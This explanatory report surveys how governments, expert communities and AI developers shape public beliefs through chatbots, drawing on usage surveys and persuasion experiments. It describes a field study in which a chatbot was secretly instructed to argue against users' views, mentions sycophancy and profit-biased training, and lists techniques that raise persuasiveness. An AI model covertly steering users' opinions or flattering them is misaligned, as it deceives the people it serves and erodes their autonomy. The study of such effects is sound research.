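# Who Shapes What People Believe During the Transition to Advanced AI: Governments, Epistemic Communities and AI Developers

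## What is the epistemic environment, and how is AI becoming part of it?

A population's epistemic environment is the set of sources, tools, institutions and habits through which its members form their beliefs. It includes schools, newspapers, official statistics, search engines and conversations at work, along with the rules of thumb people use to decide which of these to trust. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, it has increasingly included AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Governments, experts and the companies that build these systems all have some influence over what the answers contain, and it is not obvious which of them has the most.

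A voter in Ohio who wants to know whether tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, raised the prices she pays cannot find out from her receipts alone. They show that a washing machine costs more than it used to, but not what it would have cost without the tariff, because wages, shipping costs and exchange rates also changed over the same period. Someone has to collect prices on a large scale and estimate what they would have been without the tariff, and she has neither the time nor the training to do it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, draw on the philosopher John Hardwig for the general point that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other people who know more.

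What she comes to believe therefore depends largely on whom she asks. The federal government publishes price statistics, but in AP-NORC's opinion survey *State of the facts 2026* (2026), only 18% of Americans trusted what it tells them about inflation and the cost of living, down from 26% two years earlier. She might turn instead to an economist in the newspaper, a Senate candidate, her brother-in-law or a chatbot, whose answer will draw on some of these other sources.

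### Governments, epistemic communities and AI developers

Governments both set the tariff and publish the statistics that voters use to judge it. They also make the laws that bind publishers and AI companies, pay for research and broadcasting, and in some countries script the news.

The economists belong to what political scientists call an epistemic community. Peter Haas gave the term its standard definition in a 1992 article in *International Organization*, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project to which they apply these. Trade economists who estimate how much of a tariff reaches shop prices come close to fitting this definition, but an association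 of importers does not, even if it reaches the same conclusion. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. He thought such groups gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand, and he and his fellow contributors studied them in cases such as the protection of the ozone layer.

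An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models and decides how they behave. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. Governments, epistemic communities and AI developers overlap. Marchal and colleagues, for example, work for Google, where they study how AI affects public knowledge, which is typical work for an epistemic community.

### How an AI answer is made

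Suppose the voter types a question about the effect of tariffs into a chatbot. Much of what shapes the reply happened months earlier.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In the process, as Marchal and colleagues note, it stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer chooses and filters the text, but people outside the company wrote most of it. A government, newspaper or university that publishes a lot therefore influences what the model learns, whether or not it means to. Courts and legislatures can also influence this by deciding which copyrighted works a developer may use.

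Post-training then shapes how the model answers, refuses and argues. The developer rewards some sample answers over others, and the model shifts towards the kind that earn reward. A reply on tariffs could lead with price studies, set out a case for and against, or decline to judge, and post-training strongly influences which of these the model does. The people who rate the sample answers have some influence, as do those who write the raters' instructions. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very capable AI, describes a less deliberate influence, in which a company could use something like its own profits as a training signal without recognising that this biases what the model tells people.

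Developers usually post-train their models to follow a behaviour policy, a written statement of how the models should act, which some developers call a model specification or a constitution. The developer writes this policy and can revise it. The effects can puzzle users. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, as he worked on his midterm ballot. He recalled that ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss politics. This time it offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose, but declined to tell him how to vote. He could not tell whether a policy had changed or he had phrased things differently. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose which sources to draw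 on. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests that developers publish their behaviour policies, and that the law ban paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer writes one for its own product, and a bank, newspaper or ministry that runs the same model on its website writes another. Changing a system prompt requires no retraining and takes effect at once, so it is probably the easiest way to alter an answer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, these organizations can also redo the post-training.

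If an AI product searches the web while it answers, a step known as retrieval, then search engines, website owners and publishers who block AI systems from their pages all affect what information the model receives. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers that seven AI products gave to voters' questions. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. Accuracy differed substantially between products and between English and Spanish, so two voters who ask the same question may get different information.

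A chatbot's answers can also depend on who is asking, because chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations and adapt to them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, measured how this affects political answers. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states sent identical questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican). With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary. It seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting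 advice. Users can switch memory off, but the model can often still see their full name, rough location and data on past usage.

The developer influences every one of these steps, and everyone else influences some. This is why Forethought expects AI to create a new means of influence. If people come to learn about the world mainly through AI systems, influencing many of those systems at once could be much easier than influencing the same number of people or organisations.

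### How many people get information this way

How much AI chatbots can influence what people believe depends first on how much people use them. The figures below cover only the United States, and most come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 49% of adults, or roughly 130 million people, use AI chatbots. About a quarter of adults use one daily. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%). While 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, only 13% use them to get news.

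*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of Americans got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August, up from 9% in 2025. About 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Among those who ever use them for news, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

AI summaries in search results reach far more people than chatbots do. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults see them at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025, and that 59% see them often or extremely often. Some of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. Even so, unless chatbot use jumped between February and August, at least a quarter of adults now see AI-written answers without ever opening a chatbot. The Anchor Change newsletter post *voters are using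 ai to fact check* predicts that many of them will "just think they Googled something."

That confusion is one reason why estimates of how many US adults use AI for elections vary so widely, from 8% to 40% "depending on how you ask", according to CITP. In an adult population of about 270 million, that range runs from some 20 million people to more than 100 million. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the low figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the vote. In that survey, 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. Someone who had consulted a chatbot about a primary in the spring, or had read an AI summary above the search results, could truthfully answer no. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic organisation,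 and the Carter Center. A question about any past use of any AI tool would catch many more people, and a difference of that sort probably accounts for much of the gap.

Pew's surveys on news show how much wording can change such a number. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether they get news from chatbots, yes or no, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. When the choices ran from "often" to "never", 25% of adults chose an answer other than "never" in 2025, and 35% did in August 2026. People who only rarely get news from chatbots seem to answer no when the only alternative is yes. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) fits this pattern. It found that 56% of adults say they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) measured intentions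 instead and found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

Percentages of users are also easy to mistake for percentages of adults. Pew found that 8% of U.S. adults use chatbots for election information, which amounts to 15% of chatbot users, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com explained in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of these people, 71% used chatbots to check things they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

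The voter with the tariff question might not appear in any of the election figures, because she could reasonably think of herself as looking something up. The share of people who search for information with chatbots (42%) is perhaps a better guide to how common deliberate questions like hers are, and the share who see search summaries (77%) is perhaps a better guide to mere exposure.

### Why the transition to advanced AI might matter specially

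Advanced AI means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and the transition is the period in which it arrives and spreads. Some researchers think accurate beliefs will be especially important during this period, because people will face large decisions in quick succession and may not be able to reverse them. Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots can already shift political views.

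In his 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden argues that most of the risk of catastrophe comes from "unforced errors", a term from tennis for mistakes that no opponent brought about. A vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to take control from humanity, and a vast majority do not want human extinction. He strongly suspects that they could also stop the exceptions from causing extinction. So if either disaster happens, the likeliest reason is that people who could have prevented it underestimated the danger. Finnveden put a rough number on this. If people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, his own probability of one would more than halve. (Beliefs are well calibrated if the things a person thinks 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.)

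The number is a personal judgement, and the argument has a weakness. A developer or government that judged the danger correctly might still press ahead if it expected a less careful rival to get there first. Better beliefs would not remove that incentive, although they could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach. Finnveden's claim covers only most of the risk, so it can hold even if some of the risk comes from such races, but anyone who thinks they are the main problem has reason to give it less weight. The claim also depends chiefly on what a fairly small group of ministers, executives and advisers believes. The wider public matters to the extent that it constrains that group. AI might itself supply the missing advice, but in Forethought's earlier *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden thought it unclear whether AI would become good at analysing these dangers before it became capable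 of causing them.

Forethought argues that good and bad epistemics (ways of working out what is true) both tend to reinforce themselves. People with sound information and reasoning tools can more easily recognise what would improve them further, while people with poor ones find it harder to tell which sources to trust, especially if someone is working to mislead them. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of epistemics improving in this way. Its example of decline is cults that require members to cut off friends and relatives who question the group.

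AI adds feedback loops of its own. Some of the text that models produce is used to train later models, so an error or bias can pass from one generation to the next. This is not automatic, because developers decide what text to include. Early AI systems also set users' expectations, which shape the market for later systems. People who grow used to confident, flattering answers may not pay for careful ones. The historical cases illustrate these loops but do not measure how strong they are.

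Forethought also describes opposing forces, but doubts they will hold as well as they used to. Distorting what a society believes has always required many willing helpers, and worse distortions provoke more opposition and attract fewer helpers. Maintaining a healthy epistemic environment also takes effort, which people neglect when things are going well, and this limits the upward spiral. AI labour could make it easy to sustain either the distortion or the maintenance. People and institutions also adapt. When they can no longer trust their information, they invent new ways of checking it, and when checking improves, deceivers become subtler. But AI may change the environment faster than people and institutions can adapt.

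There are also limits to how well or badly informed people can become. Some things will stay uncertain however good the tools are, though Forethought sees a great deal of room for improvement before reaching that limit. People are also not infinitely suggestible, and they can often compare what they hear with events or with what people in other countries say. Forethought worries that AI could make such comparisons harder, so that people could be misled further than they can be now. Some claims are already harder to check than others. The Ohio voter can roughly check a claim about prices against her own shopping, but she has no comparable way to check a claim about what a developer's unreleased model can do.

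## How much can AI systems change what people believe?

Suppose an AI developer wanted to change the Ohio voter's mind about tariffs. If she agreed to discuss them for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade her, experiments suggest that her view would shift by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the shift would last a month. If the chatbot instead slipped an argument into its answers whenever her everyday questions allowed it, a large field experiment suggests that her view would barely move. Much of the disagreement about AI and public opinion is about which of these is closer to ordinary use.

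AI could also affect beliefs without trying to persuade anyone. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms that could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand over thinking they would otherwise do themselves. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas available to both narrows. Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. Several of these researchers also ran persuasion experiments, and the evidence on persuasion is much better than the evidence on the other two mechanisms.

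### What a single conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Some participants talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Relative to the control group, the persuasive chats moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

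Part of this effect comes from the conversation itself. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. These percentages imply that the messages alone shifted opinion by about 7 points, so AI text can persuade people who never reply to it. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried the same approach on real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Over three to five rounds of dialogue, a model argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than video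 adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautioned in a press release that it is unclear whether a real campaign would get the same result, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

People who change their opinion may still not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the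 cause, whereas the effect on attitudes came mostly from people who did not. A campaign might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers were paying people to take part in the study.

AI systems are also more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, in which AI systems competed against people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The human experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still more persuasive. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children. The humans could not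 use their voices or faces in these typed exchanges.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the choices available to a developer or anyone else with access to a model. The gains below are in points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version rather than August 2024) | 3.5 |
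| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o seem to be about the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers project from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The projection is based on models from 2025 and earlier, but the comparison suggests that a developer's post-training decisions can affect persuasion more than the scale of its models does.

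The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and this second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A political party or a government with modest resources could do the same, but it would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, whereas the big developers already have users.

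Most of these changes seem to work by getting the model to make more factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested. This is only an association, but the contest with human experts supports this explanation. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

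Facts seem to matter much less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. Of the eight strategies in the second petition experiment, the one built on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques produced the most, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between how much a condition changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. But they had only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

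Information about the user added least, which is surprising given how many people worry about microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor political messages. That worry spread after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for its role in the 2016 US election. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford's Reuters Institute, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that later research has largely debunked claims about microtargeting, and that people now have the same fear about AI.

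In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue with participants about immigration and the minimum wage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Are more persuasive answers less accurate?

Across the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered that share to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

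The false claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When one large model was told to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model asked to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of well-supported ones.

In all three countries where Lin and colleagues studied elections, models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that backed their opponents, according to Nature Asia. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai think the cause may be an imbalance in what the models "know", which can spread errors unevenly even when models are told to be truthful. If so, a developer could unintentionally mislead one side's voters more than the other's.

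### Can AI correct false beliefs?

In the best-known early study, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), Rand attributes this to evidence-based dialogue. Other researchers have since run variations of the experiment. According to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people's belief in such theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations in nine trials of AI dialogues. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. On one of Velez and colleagues' questionnaires, 0.36 standard deviations was about half a point on a five-point scale.) Simon adds that chatbots have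 reduced concerns about HPV vaccination and increased support for climate action.

Wardle (2026) points out that this research has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude in randomised trials. In a trial, researchers arrange for people to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Outside a trial, someone convinced that a vaccine is dangerous may never ask a chatbot about it, or may ask only for help defending her view.

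It is also unclear whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones in these conversations. Fabrication did not make a model more persuasive, but models that made more claims were less accurate, and this did not make them less persuasive. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic possibility in which political camps compete to find or invent facts for their models to use, and then try to take over the institutions that produce facts. The newspapers and statistical agencies that models learn from would be obvious targets.

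### Why some researchers doubt that AI will sway the public

In Hear This Idea's GPT-4-era interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that people greatly overestimate how gullible others are. Drawing on work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, he argues that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them because being easy to deceive is harmful. By default, they reject claims that don't fit what they already believe. A good argument or a trusted source can overcome this, but a source needs time to earn trust and can lose it quickly, for example when people learn they were fooled by a deepfake it posted.

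On this view, AI changes little by making propaganda easier to produce, because there was already plenty of it. The internet is full of climate denial and election denial. Getting people's attention and then convincing them is harder. Williams cites research finding that fabricated news is a small part of what people see online and mostly reaches a fringe of active users who already agree with it. Many people look for justifications of what they already think, in what he calls a marketplace of rationalisations. He suspects that distrust of reliable sources does more damage than trust in unreliable ones.

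Williams expects good arguments to change people's opinions a little, with effects that fade, and he thinks behaviour is harder to change than opinions. The petition experiments do not fit the last point well, because a few minutes of chat produced many signatures, though mostly from people who were already sympathetic.

Simon makes a similar argument about elections. Political messages compete for scarce attention, voters are sceptical of them, and people discount information from politicians and news outlets they dislike. He expects people to treat chatbots the same way. He also notes that the experiments paid people to talk to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues concede this and say it is unclear whether people would sustain demanding political discussions outside a survey. Simon worries more that governments, parties and the news media will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

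Williams limits his argument to systems roughly like today's and declines to predict what superintelligent AI would do. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, is about much more persuasive systems. It warns that highly persuasive AI could stop ideologies from losing followers and changing as they pass from person to person. In the extreme, society might split into isolated ideological groups or settle into stable authoritarianism.

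### What happened in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested the sceptics' argument between June and October 2026. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and the other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used the app normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with a hidden instruction. For the next eight weeks, this version argued against the participant's own position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have firm views about it and it comes up easily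 when people talk about money or work.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an open conversation by 21 points.

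The sceptics were right about attention. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's app, but 40% still never saw a mention. Most other issues would have given the chatbot fewer chances to raise them. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

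Scarce attention does not fully explain the result. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention contains too little argument to persuade much. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded over time, since it was larger (0.099) among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the final day, though this group was not chosen at random.

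The experiment gives less support to the idea that people only accept what they already believe. Participants' existing views were challenged in the open conversation, which still had a large effect on the same kind of people, users of the same app. Participants with the altered chatbot showed some sign of the wariness Williams describes. They were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it no less during the study and trusted it about as much. A developer that altered a commercial chatbot this way might lose some customers.

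The Ohio voter, by contrast, brings up tariffs herself, so a chatbot could slant its answer to influence her without waiting for an opening. For example, it could lead with the studies that support one side. The closest evidence is a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to be positive about social media or to give a balanced account. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

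How much this matters depends on how often people ask such questions when they aren't paid to. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and they may have different interests. But if the figures are roughly typical, a person who uses a chatbot every day would bring up politics, public policy or social issues a couple of times a month.

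Velez and colleagues list other reasons why a determined company might achieve more than they did. They changed only the system prompt and kept their instruction deliberately mild, whereas a developer could use post-training to make a model more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. Their participants had also used the app for only a month before the persuasion began, and knew they were in a study. But other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, such as choosing an issue on which few people have firm views. Anything a chatbot does to persuade people also has to appear in its answers, where outside auditors can look for it.

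On balance, the field evidence makes it unlikely that developers could secretly swing opinion on issues their users never ask about. Slanted answers to questions users do ask seem a more plausible way for a developer to shape beliefs, but the field evidence is much less informative about them.

### Leaving the judgement to AI

Many people have no view on a question until they ask a chatbot about it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covers cases where someone accepts a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. The Ohio voter might ask the chatbot to compare price studies and weigh them herself, or she might adopt its verdict. Adopting the verdict could change only that one belief, or it could also change others, such as whom she blames for inflation.

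There is still little research on the consequences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. But the link could also exist because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. The review concludes that nobody has yet established whether conversational AI causes lasting offloading.

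The evidence is better for a narrower effect called automation bias. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) summarises research in which people accepted AI suggestions even when they were wrong. Obstacles such as prompts to reflect before accepting an answer made people more critical again. So a developer can affect how much people defer to its product through the product's design as well as the content of its answers, though it may have little commercial reason to add such obstacles.

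### Do AI systems make people think alike?

When many people consult the same few AI systems, they can end up making the same mistakes. Ordinarily, some errors in a large group cancel out because people rely on different sources. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that shared systems would make people's decisions correlated, and describes a feedback loop that could sustain this pattern as AI-influenced choices become training data for later models. It also lists possible checks on the loop, including models from different cultures, systems that adapt to each user and people's reluctance to trust algorithms. It describes the long-run consequences as unknown.

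So far the measured effects are small. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT models came out, but rises in some other periods, using data on real use of the models. It also describes a review by de Rooij and Biskjaer, combining 19 studies, which found that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike. Those studies concern tasks such as coming up with ideas, so they are only indirect evidence about political beliefs. Personalisation could also make people's views less alike, since CITP found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards each user's own party.

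Williams thinks some convergence would be welcome. He argues in an essay that social media moved influence from experts towards the public, and that AI chatbots are moving it back. Roper (2026) quotes the essay with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* discusses an article that found some support for this argument in the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative", according to the news site Hvylya, and says it rests mostly on his own experience of using chatbots. He also acknowledges that experts are sometimes wrong, and that it could be dangerous if AI left fewer people disagreeing with them.

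## How can the influence of different actors be compared?

Experiments on persuasion measure how far a conversation moves the person having it. Comparing a ministry, a network of scientists and an AI developer also requires knowing how many people each of them gets through to, how freely each can choose what to say, and what those people are in a position to decide. A simple measure multiplies these together:

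influence = reach × average change in belief × discretion × decision weight

Nobody can measure all four factors well, and the last is largely a matter of judgement, so their product is only an aid to thinking. It mainly helps show where people disagree. For example, two people who rank governments and developers differently may agree about reach and persuasion and disagree only about whose decisions matter.

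Economists have built a similar measure for the news media. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make electoral decisions they would not make if reporting were unbiased. To calculate the maximum power an organisation could have, Prat assumes that its owner has complete discretion and cares only about helping one party, and that its audience takes the news at face value (World Economic Forum, 2014). The index doesn't need decision weights because every voter has one vote in an election, but decisions about advanced AI are rarely made that way.

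### Estimating the four factors

For most actors, the main expense in persuading people is reaching them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes using adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Even with a dollar offered for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert wrote two or more messages. The paper estimates that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. A developer whose product is already popular avoids the cost of reaching people.

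Experiments can measure the average change in belief, but people pay more attention in a survey than at home. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advert's effect in their survey experiment would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video, but they deliberately used the lowest expert answer (1%) for the video and did not discount the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per vote.

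An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If a chatbot moved Democrats left and Republicans right by the same amount, the average change would be zero even though everyone's views had moved. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers record both the direction and the size of each change.

Discretion can range from 0, for an actor that cannot change what it tells people, to 1, for an actor that nobody can stop from changing it. Discretion mattered in a British merger case in 2017, when 21st Century Fox wanted to buy the broadcaster Sky. The deal would have put Sky's news under the same family's control as *The Times* and *The Sun*. The competition regulator calculated that the combined group would get about 10% of the attention that people in the UK gave to news. The BBC and ITN each had a larger share, but the regulator noted that the BBC's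 funding and governance require it to be impartial, and that ITN's three channels are editorially separate. It recommended allowing the merger only if Fox sold Sky News.

One could estimate an AI developer's discretion from how long its past attempts to slant a model lasted before staff, journalists or customers forced a reversal. But an actor has less discretion when it attempts a more ambitious change. A mild slant might last for years, while a blatant one might last only a day. Multiplying the largest possible change by the discretion an actor has over a mild one will therefore overstate its influence.

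Estimating decision weight means picking a decision, listing the people with a say in it, and asking how much the likely outcome would change if one of them changed their mind. For advanced AI, the list is long. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *Advanced AI governance* includes AI companies, suppliers of computing hardware, governments, standard-setting bodies, international organisations, civil society and the media. It also covers how some of these actors can influence others. A person with no formal say may therefore still have some weight, for example because a minister listens to her.

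### A billion users and 300 officials

Suppose a government has to decide whether a developer may release a powerful new model. The 300 officials who will decide all read a technical briefing on the model's risks. Meanwhile, a chatbot with a billion users gives slightly slanted answers to political questions. The figures below are rough, and most are assumptions.

| Input | Chatbot | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
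| Audience | 1 billion (sourced) | 300 (assumed) |
| Share who receive the information | 4% (sourced for conversations, assumed for users) | 100% (assumed) |
| Change in belief among them, in percentage points | 2 (inferred from a field experiment) | 20 (assumed) |
| Discretion | 0.25 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Product before decision weight | 200,000 | 30 |

OpenAI said in July that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

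The 4% comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, for which Zu (2026) used AI models to classify 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them. People were looking for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, and giving opinions or arguing in only 9.4%. Zu's definition of politics is broad enough to include help with a benefits form, and he warns that his datasets do not represent all AI users. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations in one dataset and 18.7% in another, which was made up of conversations people had chosen to share. Because the 4% is a percentage of conversations, the percentage of users who ask something political over a year is probably far higher.

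The 2-point estimate is double the average shift that Velez and colleagues found from hidden persuasion, because their average includes participants who never received an argument. The true figure could be close to zero, or above 2 points if users ask about the subject directly.

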